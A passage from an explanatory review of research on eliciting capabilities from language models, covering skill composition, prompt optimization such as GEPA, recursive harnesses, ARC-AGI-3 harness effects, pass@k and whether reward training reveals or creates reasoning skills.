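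Liu and colleagues' remedy is to number the stages of the combined task and write every simple example as a combined one with parts missing, which shows where the example belongs. An example of opposites becomes "Step1: * Dry Lie, Step2: Wet Stand, Step3: ???", and an example of swapping has the question marks at Step1 instead. With 30 examples of each simple task and two of the combined task, the 12 models averaged 64% without written steps, 67% with ordinary written steps and 73% with the numbered format. The numbered format scored highest for ten of the models.

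They also proved that this information can greatly reduce the number of examples a learner needs. A learner that treats a chain of *T* steps as one large task needs a number of examples proportional to *T*. If it is given the step that each example illustrates, the number it needs for each step grows only with the logarithm of *T*. The proof shows that a suitable learning method exists, but not that language models use it.

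### What reconciles the two results

In both studies, a model benefits from seeing skills combined, but the studies present the single skills differently. Chen and colleagues describe each skill under its own heading and name it in every step that uses it. In Liu and colleagues' basic set-up, examples of single skills and of combinations are mixed in the same format, so the model has to work out which is which. The numbered format restores some of that information, and accuracy rises. Liu and colleagues suggest that phrases such as "by the Pythagorean Theorem" may serve the same purpose in ordinary text.

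The labels probably do not explain the whole difference, since an average of 73% is well short of perfect. Chen and colleagues got their best results from ChatGPT, GPT-4 and a late version of GPT-3, while Liu and colleagues used open models, some with only seven billion weights. The skills in Chen's study also had meaningful names, whereas Liu's study used symbols that the models had to learn from the examples. Both results are consistent with the idea that a prompt can make a model combine skills if it also shows how they fit together. Listing more skills without showing how to combine them can make the model worse.

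### Skills learned separately as prompts

A more demanding test joins two prompts that each bring out one skill and checks whether the combined prompt brings out both. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) runs this test with soft prompts, which consist of vectors instead of words. The researchers kept the models' weights fixed and trained a block of 20 vectors for each skill. Some skills transformed strings of digits, and others edited a short record containing a name, a city and a total.

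One block, for example, makes a model move the first digit of a string to the end, which turns 26647378 into 66473782. Another makes it swap neighbouring digits, which turns that result into 66747328. Most blocks worked almost perfectly alone. The researchers then put two blocks in one prompt, in the right order, and asked for the final answer.

Seven models from the Qwen and Gemma families had average accuracies between 0.9% and 7.6% when asked to combine two skills directly. When the researchers ran the model twice, giving it the first result as the input for the second skill, accuracy was between 88% and 100%. Some advantage is unsurprising, because the second method uses more computation and provides a written intermediate result. However, the models could directly combine the same blocks with operations that had appeared beside them in training, such as reversing the digits, with a median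 accuracy of 100%.

Position was part of the problem. Leaving 20 unused positions between a block and the digits disabled nearly every skill the researchers tested. Retraining the blocks with random material inserted made them much more robust, but a second skill still often suppressed the first.

The researchers then trained blocks beside other learned blocks on two of the Qwen models. Median accuracy on the combinations rose to 98.0% and 95.3%. When they replaced the partner blocks with new ones trained separately for the same operations, accuracy on the combinations fell to 12.7% and 0.5%, even though each new block scored at least 90% alone. The learned combination depended on particular vectors and did not carry over to other vectors with the same effect. A model that performs two skills reliably under separate prompts therefore may not perform both when those prompts are joined.

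Repairing a failed combination could also damage the individual skills. When the researchers adjusted one block using eight examples of the combined task, that block's median accuracy on its own skill fell to between 1% and 23%. Training on the original skill at the same time kept it at 89% or above. On the smallest Qwen model, after repairs with much more data, accuracy reached 90.4% on the combinations used in the repair, but only 10.4% on combinations whose first skill was left out of it.

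Petrov and colleagues trained a prefix on a combined task, and it made a small model sort numbers and add 1 to each. In *When Skills Fail to Compose*, each block was trained on a single skill, and joined blocks usually failed to combine the skills. The two studies suggest that a prompt for a combination of skills can exist even when joining the prompts for the individual skills doesn't work.

Ordinary instructions worked better than soft prompts, which are unlike anything a user would type. The researchers wrote a document for each record-editing skill, with a procedure and two worked examples, and gave the largest Qwen model two documents at a time. On 16 of 18 pairs of skills that changed different parts of the record, the model did about as well applying both skills in one run as in two. It did clearly worse in one run on all six pairs where both skills changed the total and the order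 mattered, such as adding 5 and doubling.

### Written skills in current agents

Many AI agents now have libraries of such documents, also called skills. *SkillsBench* (2026) compares agents with and without them on 87 tasks. Carefully prepared documents raised the score of an agent running Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash from 41.1% to 48.2%. Documents that agents wrote for themselves were not an adequate substitute. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) likewise found no reliable benefit from model-written documents in data science.

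A relevant document can make up for much of the difference between models. In *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026), the open model GLM 5.1 scored 91.1 with such a document, close to Claude Opus 4.8's 92.7. But *SkillAudit* (2026) reports that adding a document made the result worse in 3.8% to 10.9% of cases, depending on the model and its harness, and more often with weaker models.

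These four studies measure whether a document helps with a task, not whether an agent can combine several documents. *When Skills Fail to Compose* cites other work from 2026 in which coding agents ran into conflicts between skills installed together, and a library of skills helped on average even though some combinations were harmful.

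## Finding the prompt: wording, automatic search and splitting the task

A few words can change what a model does. In the best-known demonstration, from 2022, Kojima and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to each question they put to a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Its accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of school arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set.

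The phrase contains no arithmetic. It gets the model to work step by step instead of answering directly, so the gain comes from extra computation as well as wording. Models trained to reason write out steps without being asked, so the phrase should help them little.

Changes to a prompt that don't alter its meaning can also affect accuracy. Sclar and colleagues varied only the format of prompts, such as spacing, capital letters and the punctuation between question and answer. LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy on a task differed by as much as 76 percentage points between two formats. A tester who used only the worse format would have concluded that the model lacked the skill.

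Newer models still have this problem, according to Zhang and colleagues, who cite research from 2024 to 2026 showing that inputs with the same meaning but different tokens can produce very different outputs. For models trained to reason, the clearest recent effects come from instructions about how to organize the work. In 2026, written tips raised GPT-5.2's score on a set of hard reasoning problems by 15 points, but only when the model also had a harness that let it act on them. In another experiment that year, a hint about how to divide the work lowered a model's score by 8 points. Neither result shows whether punctuation still matters as much as it did for LLaMA-2.

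### Automatic search

People usually improve prompts by trial and error. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, handed this work to a language model. GEPA improves the prompts of a system that may call a model several times, and it leaves the model's weights alone. It works as follows:

1. Start a pool with one simple prompt, and record its score on each question in a validation set.
2. Pick a prompt from the pool and run the system on a few training questions.
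3. Collect the model's written reasoning, the output of any tools, the scores, and comments from the scoring program, such as the error message from code that failed.
4. Show all this to a language model, which works out what went wrong and writes a revised prompt.
5. Try the revised prompt on the same few questions. If the score improves, add the prompt to the pool and score it on the validation set.
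6. Repeat until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the best average score on the validation set.

The choice in step 2 keeps the search from settling too early on one approach. Suppose prompt A scores 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2 on three validation questions, B scores 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, and C scores 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. B has the highest average, so a greedy search would always revise B. GEPA instead chooses among the prompts that score highest on at least one question, in proportion to how many they lead. A leads on two questions and B on one, so GEPA picks A two-thirds of the time and B one-third. It drops C, which doesn't lead on any. GEPA can also merge two prompts from the pool, so that improvements from one line of revisions carry over to another.

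One of the test systems answers questions that require two searches. Its original prompt for the second search was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." GEPA's version for GPT-4.1 Mini, a small OpenAI model, is many times longer. It explains that the first search often finds documents about only one part of the question, and instructs the model to search for the missing part instead of rephrasing the question. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region's population, such as that of the Madeira archipelago.

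GPT-4.1 Mini could presumably already notice a gap in a summary and write a search query. The prompt tells it to use the first skill to guide the second, much as the capability explosion hypothesis would predict. But the prompt also contains facts that the model didn't otherwise have, such as that the first search used the user's original question. Some of the improvement therefore comes from new information about the system.

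Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes the model's weights. They used Alibaba's open model Qwen3 8B and six tasks, including competition mathematics, questions that require two searches, and following detailed instructions. GEPA outperformed GRPO by 6% on average and by up to 20%. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts, which are complete attempts with a score, while GEPA used as few as about 700, or one thirty-fifth as many. Across both Qwen3 8B and GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA's total gain was 13%, compared with 5.6% for MIPROv2, the leading earlier prompt optimizer.

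So on these tasks, improving the prompt while leaving the weights fixed raised performance more than a substantial amount of training did. The comparison with GRPO covers one small model and a fixed training budget, and longer training might have overtaken the prompts. GEPA also needs questions with answers that can be scored, so it offers little help in finding an ability that nobody has thought to test.

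### A harness that splits the task

A prompt can also tell the model to divide a task among many separate calls to a language model. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab built a harness for this in *Recursive Language Models* (2025). Suppose a user supplies a list of 5,000 questions and wants to know how many are about a place. The harness stores the list in a programming environment and gives the main model only its length and beginning, so the main model never reads the whole list. The model then writes a program that cuts the list into a hundred batches and asks a fresh model call to label the questions in each. The program counts the questions labelled as being about a place, and the harness returns the total.

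Many other harnesses let a model delegate work to copies of itself, but the model has to write out each request. In this one, a few lines of code can launch thousands of calls.

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab used GPT-5 to write the programs and the cheaper GPT-5-mini to answer most of the smaller calls. They tested four kinds of task: questions about large collections of code, research questions whose answers are spread over a thousand documents, counting the labels in a list, and finding all pairs of list entries that meet a condition. The table gives scores out of 100.

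| Method | Code | Documents | Counting | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5 in OpenCode, with the text in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive harness, programs only | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive harness, one level of calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Recursive harness, up to three levels of calls | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

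GPT-5 alone failed the document task simply because the documents come to at least six million tokens and its context window, the most text it can take in at once, holds 272,000. Once OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, could keep the text in a file, it did about as well as the recursive harness on code and slightly better on documents. For those tasks, storing the text outside the context window was the important change.

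The pairs task has an input of only 32,000 tokens, which GPT-5 can read without difficulty, but GPT-5 alone scored almost nothing. Letting it write programs raised the score to 43.9, and letting those programs call a model raised it to as much as 76.0. A program can compare every pair without missing any, but a person or model has to read each entry and decide what kind of question it is. The harness combined GPT-5's skill at programming with a model's ability to label text, without changing either model's weights.

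### The "mismanaged geniuses" hypothesis

In *The "Mismanaged Geniuses" Hypothesis*, Zhang, Li and Khattab (April 2026) generalize from such results, arguing that AI models are "already good enough for the next leap in capabilities" and that people use them badly. In these results, each call to the model performs a task it can already do, and a program outside the network combines the outputs. In the strongest version of the capability explosion, a prompt makes the network itself combine its skills.

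LongCoT, a benchmark that Motwani and colleagues published the same month, seemed to show the opposite. Each of its problems consists of smaller, interdependent problems that a model can solve separately. The best models solved fewer than 10% of the full problems. On LongCoT-mini, an easier set of about 500 problems, GPT-5.2 scored highest, at 38.7%.

Motwani and colleagues had also tried a recursive harness, which reportedly did worse than the model alone in most cases. They argued that dividing a long text is different from dividing a task. They thought recursive harnesses suit sequential work or looking things up, but do poorly when the parts of a problem depend on one another in a branching network.

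In *A Mini Exercise on the Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis (RLMs on LongCoT)*, Zhang and Khattab ran GPT-5.2 in their own harness. The model scored 50.6% overall, but the gain was very uneven.

| | Mathematics | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 26.0% | 37.0% | 40.4% | 53.6% | 36.6% | 38.7% |
| GPT-5.2 in the harness | 5.6% | 50.0% | 11.0% | 86.7% | 93.0% | 50.6% |

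The largest gains were in logic and chess, where a program can search for the answer. Motwani and colleagues had warned that running code inflates scores on these two subjects. On the other three subjects, the average score fell from about 34% to 22%, which fits their account better than it fits the hypothesis.

Zhang and Khattab then read the failed attempts. In most of them, the harness had run out of time because the model tried to solve a mathematics or computer science step by brute force and crashed the programming environment. Sometimes the model divided the problem sensibly and delegated the parts, but it rarely checked the answers. They thought better instructions could prevent these mistakes.

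They asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to study the attempts and write tips for GPT-5.2. The resulting prompt, which is the same for every subject, describes how LongCoT problems are structured, works through an invented example and warns against brute force. The tips raised the score to 65.6%. Gains in chess and logic alone cannot account for this. Assuming the five subjects count roughly equally, GPT-5.2 would need about 43% on the other three to reach that total even if it got every chess and logic problem right, well above the 34% it managed on its own.

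Zhang and Khattab also had Claude Code write similar tips for GPT-5.2 without the harness, and spent more time revising them. The model generally did worse with these tips than with its original prompt. They suggest that the model understood how to divide the problem but could not keep track of all the parts in a single chain of reasoning. If so, carrying out a plan takes a skill beyond knowing the plan, and the prompt did not supply that skill.

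The exercise shows that GPT-5.2 could solve many more of these problems than its original score suggested, but it is weaker evidence about why. The harness let the model both run code and split tasks, and no version of the experiment tested either alone. The tips came from failures on the same problems used for the final score, so they may suit those problems unusually well. A fairer test would apply them to LongCoT problems that Claude Code had not seen. The experiment also covers only one benchmark, and the tips told GPT-5.2 how that benchmark's problems fit together. Still, Motwani and colleagues' explanation cannot be entirely right, because the same model in the same kind of harness did much better with some advice.

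### Training a model to split tasks

A model that needs outside tips hasn't learned to manage itself. In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported trying to teach a model to do this. They trained Qwen3-30B, another Alibaba model, with reinforcement learning on six kinds of short task, then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. In the most extreme case, the model practised finding two items in texts of up to 64,000 tokens, then had to find eight in texts of up to four million.

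When the model was trained inside the recursive harness, its scores on the long tasks rose roughly in step with its scores on the short ones. A version trained without the harness often learned the short tasks better but improved much less on the long ones. The harness helps with long tasks because a program that labels 50 batches of text will also label 5,000, and each call still receives a short, familiar request. Zhang and colleagues call such a task "locally in-distribution", meaning that each call is familiar even if the whole task is new.

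Most of this repeats the same procedure more times, such as taking the last letters of twelve words after an example with two. Another test came closer to a new combination of skills. The researchers trained the model to sort questions by type, then asked it to sort messages, some of them spam. The plan was familiar, but each step needed a different skill from the one used in training. The recursive harness again transferred best.

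Training on short tasks helped less when the new tasks needed a different plan. On eight harder benchmarks, it raised Qwen3-30B's average in the harness from 15.3 to 22.3, no better than the 22.6 the untrained model had scored without the harness. The stronger Qwen3.8-27B rose only from 46.1 to 48.5. To improve further, the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 work out a suitable program for each benchmark and invent practice tasks that the same program would solve. Training on about 8,000 successful attempts at these tasks produced RLM-27B, which had learned the plans Claude found and averaged 58.5.

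The final experiment in the paper tested whether RLM-27B could combine whole tasks. The researchers chose 87 tasks that it solved 97.5% of the time and strung them together in random sets of four. The model had to answer each task correctly, in at most two attempts, to see the next. If its successes were independent, it should have completed at least 90% of the sets, but it completed 55.2%. The 97.5% slightly overstates the model's success rate, since the researchers picked tasks it did well on, but the true rate would have to be about 86% to explain the result.

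RLM-27B had been doing all four tasks in one growing conversation. When the researchers added a hint to solve one task and pass the rest to a fresh copy of the harness, its success rate fell to 47.2%. After they trained it on examples of this, the rate rose to 77.5%. Qwen3.8-27B, which had not learned the individual tasks reliably, did not improve with either the hint or the training. Ramesh and colleagues' small models similarly needed practice at combining functions as well as practice at each one.

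### The ARC-AGI-3 scores

The largest published effects of a harness in 2026 come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the nonprofit ARC Prize. The model receives a grid of coloured squares and a list of permitted actions, and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score depends on how many actions it uses compared with people playing for the first time, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that the model finished 60% of the games.

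ARC Prize keeps its standard harness plain to make weaknesses visible and comparisons fair. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 with this harness. The result puzzled OpenAI, because the same model had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, and had finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score largely to two features of the harness.

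After every action, the harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part, so the model also lost its early observations. OpenAI's own products keep the reasoning and use compaction, which replaces a conversation with a summary when it gets too long. OpenAI trains its models to work this way.

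With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. It completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, considers general settings like these fair if every customer can use them and testers report them clearly. He objects to harnesses designed for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format.

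When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between calls and uses compaction. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at several levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
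| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

People usually compare the best score in each column, 62.7% and 99.9%. At equal effort, the gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 60 points at medium. More thinking helped a lot in the standard harness and hardly at all in the adapter, as one would expect if the model spent much of its thinking recovering what it had already worked out. The adapter's 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with about $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

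But preserved reasoning may not be the whole explanation. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning turned off. That run had no private reasoning to preserve, so the benefit presumably came from how the adapter handled the rest of the record.

The harness accounts for only part of the progress between models. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but those scores came from different harnesses. TNW's fairer comparison uses the standard harness for both models, where Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. That 55-point difference is larger than the gap between Astra's best scores with the two harnesses.

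ARC Prize's *Results* lists Astra's successor, GPT-6.2, at 100.00% on ARC-AGI-3, dated November 17, 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 70.3% in the standard harness. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% without. The choice of harness also changes which model leads. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard harness with 81.2%, but in ARC Prize's results table it scores 97.72%, below GPT-6.2.

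These figures are unusually clear evidence of an elicitation gap, because the same weights produced both scores. GPT-6.2 Astra still had a gap of about 30 points, although its developer had known about the problem since July. Anyone who saw only the standard result would have badly underestimated the model.

The improvement with the adapter is not, by itself, evidence that it made the models combine skills in new ways. To learn a game in either harness, a model has to explore, infer rules, remember them and plan, but the standard harness kept erasing what the model had worked out. A person who forgot their reasoning after every chess move would play badly, and would improve once allowed to remember it, without having learned to combine anything new. The adapter contains no advice about which skills to use together. The tests also didn't measure the skills separately, which would be necessary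 to tell a failure to combine them from a failure of memory.

A harness called Schema comes closer to testing the combination of skills, because it prescribes a way of playing. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, have the model decide which objects matter, write the rules of the game as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games this way, compared with 13.33% in the standard harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings. Part of the extra gain comes from replays, because the harness reran any game with a score below 80, using a higher reasoning effort, and kept the better result. The rest of the gain suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol could write programs, test them and plan with them, but did not reliably combine these skills without being told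 to.

By September, GPT-6 Astra was doing something similar with less direction. ARC Prize observed that it turned unfamiliar games into sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track them and plan its moves.

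## Whether prompting and training reveal a skill or create it

A prompt that improves a model's answers may bring out a method the model already has, or it may supply one. Anwar and colleagues give the example of a model that can add and learns to multiply from a prompt spelling out the algorithm. The model then multiplies correctly, though its weights haven't changed. It seems wrong to say it could multiply all along, since the method came from whoever wrote the prompt. But the prompt contained no products, and a model that couldn't add or follow instructions would have gained nothing from it.

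A prompt reveals a skill if the model's weights already contain the method, and creates one if the prompt has to supply the method. If prompts mostly reveal skills, anyone who happens to find the right few words can bring out an ability nobody has tested, but if they mostly create skills, each new ability requires someone who already knows how to do the task.

### Telling the two apart

One way to test whether a prompt reveals a skill or creates it is to shorten the prompt until it stops working. If the words "use long multiplication" work as well as a page of instructions, the model had already learned the method. By this test, "Let's think step by step" did not create GPT-3's skill at arithmetic, because the prompt doesn't explain how to do any.

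Another test is to try one fixed prompt on many new tasks. Two-digit multiplication has 8,100 possible problems, too many for a page of instructions to list every answer. If the same page works for all of them, the model must be doing the calculation. The page may still have supplied the method, so the test is more informative when the tasks need different methods. The LongCoT tips are a mixed case because they covered several subjects but only one benchmark.

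Testers should also try an irrelevant prompt of the same length, because filler alone can improve results, as Greenblatt's strings of numbers did. If a page of filler improves multiplication as much as a page of instructions does, the model learned nothing from the instructions.

A tester can check whether a prompt revealed a model's ability to multiply or created it by removing the prompt and asking the same question many times. If the model occasionally multiplies correctly by a valid method, its weights support multiplication, and the prompt only made success more likely.

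### Counting rare successes

The usual measure of rare successes is pass@k. To estimate the chance of at least one correct answer in *k* attempts, testers draw *n* answers, count the *c* correct ones and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* answers from *n*, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* wrong ones. The fraction is therefore the chance that *k* randomly picked answers are all wrong.

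Suppose 2 of 100 answers are correct. One answer picked at random has a 2% chance of being correct, so pass@1 is 2%. If 50 different answers are picked at random, the chance of missing both correct ones is 50/100 × 49/99, or about 25%, so pass@50 is about 75%.

The formula comes from a 2021 paper on code-writing models by Mark Chen and colleagues. It is right on average because its errors cancel over many questions. A model with a true success rate of exactly 2% would succeed at least once in 50 new attempts 64% of the time. The estimate of 75% is too high for that model, but the estimate would have been 50% if only one of the 100 answers had been correct, and 0% if none had been.

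A success found this way is stronger evidence than a failure. If a model fails 1,000 times in a row, its success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, and a better prompt might raise it.

### Base models and training by reward

The same measure can test whether training reveals skills or creates them. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model answers each mathematics or programming question many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the correct ones more likely. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after this training on mathematics, programming and questions about images.

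The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models they were trained from overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

A hypothetical example with two problems shows how this can happen. Before training, a model solves the first problem 10% of the time and the second 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%, but its pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%. Training has made the model more reliable on average but reduced the number of problems it can solve at all.

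Yue and colleagues tested models on a set of problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and found that a base model could solve nearly every problem its trained version solved. They also found that base models gave high probability to the solutions the trained models wrote, though they checked this on only two problems. They concluded that reward training had brought out existing reasoning without adding any. Training on solutions written by a stronger model, by contrast, raised a model's score however many attempts it was given.

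Some of the base model's correct answers could be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of producing the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it got right on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and for five of six on AIME. The programming results are also evidence against guessing, since guessed code almost never passes a full set of tests. Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain the main result, although the AIME sample is tiny. Wen and colleagues replied in 2025 that training on right answers also encourages correct reasoning and can extend what a model can solve.

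The length of training is a more serious uncertainty. In one of Yue and colleagues' runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. They left open whether much more training would take a model beyond what its base model can do. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) studied prolonged training and concluded that it does. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for training that follows a curriculum.

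### Better answers from the same weights

If reward training only makes a model favour solutions it could already write, a different way of sampling might do the same without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed raising the probability of each complete answer to a power, such as 4, and sampling in proportion to the results. This shifts probability from less likely answers to more likely ones.

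Suppose a model has three possible answers. One begins with "First" and has probability 0.4. The other two begin with "Maybe" and have probability 0.3 each. Raising these probabilities to the fourth power gives 0.0256, 0.0081 and 0.0081, so once they are rescaled to sum to 1, the model picks the "First" answer 61% of the time. Lowering the temperature, the usual way to make a model less random, applies the power to one word at a time. The first word is "Maybe" with probability 0.6 and "First" with probability 0.4, so the "First" answer falls to 16%. Applying the power to complete answers avoids favoring an opening just because it has many mediocre continuations.

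No computer can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate the result. Their program takes a draft, picks a random point in it, and has the model rewrite everything after that point. It then keeps or rejects the new version based on the probabilities the model assigns to the two versions, and repeats. The program uses no information about which answers are correct. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, it nearly matched reward training, and on a programming test it did better. This is good evidence that those base models were more capable than ordinary sampling had shown.

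The method does less well on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, applied it to Qwen3-4B-Base, a small Alibaba model, and compared it with a version trained by reward. On 120 AIME problems, reward training raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. On the AIME problems where they tried the sampling method, it was no better overall than always choosing the most likely next token. The method also made the model repeat itself more and leave more answers unfinished, so the sampler may have caused part of the failure, and the result doesn't prove that the weights lacked the ability.

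Zhang, Lu and colleagues got a larger gain by forcing the base model to begin its answer with "Alright". Accuracy rose to 13.2%, an increase equal to 35% of the gain from reward training. The trained model always began with this word. "Alright" contains no mathematics, so it must have brought out something the base model could already do. It may act as a cue that careful working follows.

To find the source of the rest of the gain, they ran both models side by side. Wherever the models' top-ranked next tokens differed, they used the trained model's token, and the base model wrote everything else. Using the trained model for about 4% of the tokens raised accuracy to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain. The base model can therefore do nearly all of the work, but 4% of an answer is still about 250 tokens, and each may determine what the model tries next. When they used the base model's own top-ranked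 token at such points, accuracy reached only 14.7%. Much of the improvement came from decisions that the base model could act on but didn't make by itself.

### Rewards for combining functions

Ordinary mathematics problems are a poor test of whether training creates the ability to combine skills, because nobody knows which combinations a model saw in pretraining. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) instead used 25 text functions with meaningless names such as func_16. One removes repeated neighbouring letters, turning "tihess" into "tihes". Another adds the reverse of a string to its end. Applying them in that order to "tihess" gives "tihessehit", while the opposite order gives "tihesehit".

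Researchers first taught Llama 3.1 8B each function by name, then used reinforcement learning to train copies of it on different problems. The copy trained on single functions solved about 90% of single-function problems, but less than 25% of those that combined two functions and almost none that combined more. The small transformers that Ramesh and colleagues trained on single functions had similar difficulty combining them.

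Practice on pairs had a much larger effect. The tests used functions that the model had learned individually but had not combined during reward training. The copy trained on pairs got 64% of these new pairs right. Its accuracy rose from about 5% to 30% on chains of three, and from 1% to 15% on chains of four. Another copy learned from its own correct answers to the same training pairs, without reinforcement learning. It got only 15% of new pairs right and never more than 2.6% of chains of three. Practice on pairs was therefore necessary, but it was not enough without reinforcement learning.

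The gain also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basic arithmetic for Countdown solved 17% of three-number puzzles before reward training on text functions, including pairs of them, and 35% after. Models without the basic arithmetic did not improve, so the training seems to have taught the model a general habit of combining skills it already had.

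Yuan and colleagues argue that Yue and colleagues found no new abilities because they used problems that base models could often solve already. In the function experiment, extra attempts let the starting model catch up with the reward-trained model on single functions and pairs, as in the earlier study. But on chains of five functions, the reward-trained model's lead grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. If training had only made existing solutions more frequent, the lead should have shrunk.

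### Why a second study found no gain

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) ran a similar experiment and got a different result. They used Qwen2.5-1.5B and a form of clock arithmetic with 11 numbers, in which 9 × 4 = 36 becomes 3. To keep the model from relying on familiar sums, they replaced the numbers with arbitrary labels. In some problems, the model had to find the result of a series of steps, and in others it had to work back from the result to the starting number. In composed problems, the answer to one part became an input to the next.

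Krishnamurthy and colleagues first trained all their models on worked solutions, then used reward training on composed problems with three to five parts. Reward training greatly improved performance on the longer problems if the worked solutions had included two-part problems. If they had not, it brought no improvement, even though the model had the skills that each part required. The researchers conclude that reward training strengthens composition but does not teach it from scratch, which they say is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

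In both studies, practice on two-part problems also improved performance on longer ones, and practice on separate skills was not enough. The studies differ in where the two-part practice came from and in several other details.

| | Yuan and colleagues | Krishnamurthy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
| Training before rewards | About 116,000 of the model's own answers | 2,048 solutions in fixed formats |
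| Shortest chains during reward training | Two functions | Three parts |
| Attempts at each question in reward training | 16 | 8 |
| Chance of guessing an answer | Close to zero | 1 in 11 |

The difficulty of the starting problems is probably the most important difference. Reward training has nothing to reinforce unless the model sometimes succeeds. If a model gets pairs right in 15% of attempts, about 93% of its groups of 16 attempts will contain at least one success. A model that starts with three-part problems may almost never solve one properly.

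A model that reasons incorrectly may still earn rewards by luck, because there are only 11 possible answers. Random guessing would produce at least one right answer in 53% of groups of eight attempts. Training would then strengthen whatever faulty reasoning came before the lucky answer. Krishnamurthy and colleagues did not test this explanation. A direct test would leave two-part problems out of the worked solutions and add them to the reward training.

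Both models had already been pretrained on a great deal of text, so neither learned to combine skills from nothing. Because nested functions are common in computer code, Llama's pretraining text almost certainly contained many examples of the notation f(g(x)). "From scratch" here means only that the worked solutions contained no compositions.

In Krishnamurthy and colleagues' other experiments, reward training mostly improved how models chose between methods. One model had learned to solve problems either forwards or backwards but picked a direction at random. Reward training taught it which direction suited which problem, and also made it better at working in each direction. Its accuracy on problems of six to nine steps rose from 47.0% to 95.7%. A model that could only work forwards barely improved, from 57.0% to 58.3%, and never developed the backward method.

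### Training on composed tasks

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found that practice helps unevenly. They trained models to update lists and other data structures. A single-step problem might ask the model to insert 4 at position 2 of the list 1, 2, 3 (counting from 0), which gives 1, 2, 4, 3. A composed problem might also ask it to delete the first item and then insert a 5.

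Training on single steps helped little with problems that combined several steps, and it helped even less when the steps were of different kinds. Training on the combined problems improved performance on them, and usually improved performance on single steps as much as training on those steps directly. In a small test with software tools, models trained to make one tool call likewise did poorly on requests that needed several.

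He and colleagues explain part of this with a bound:

chance of failing the whole task ≤ coverage factor × error rate on single steps

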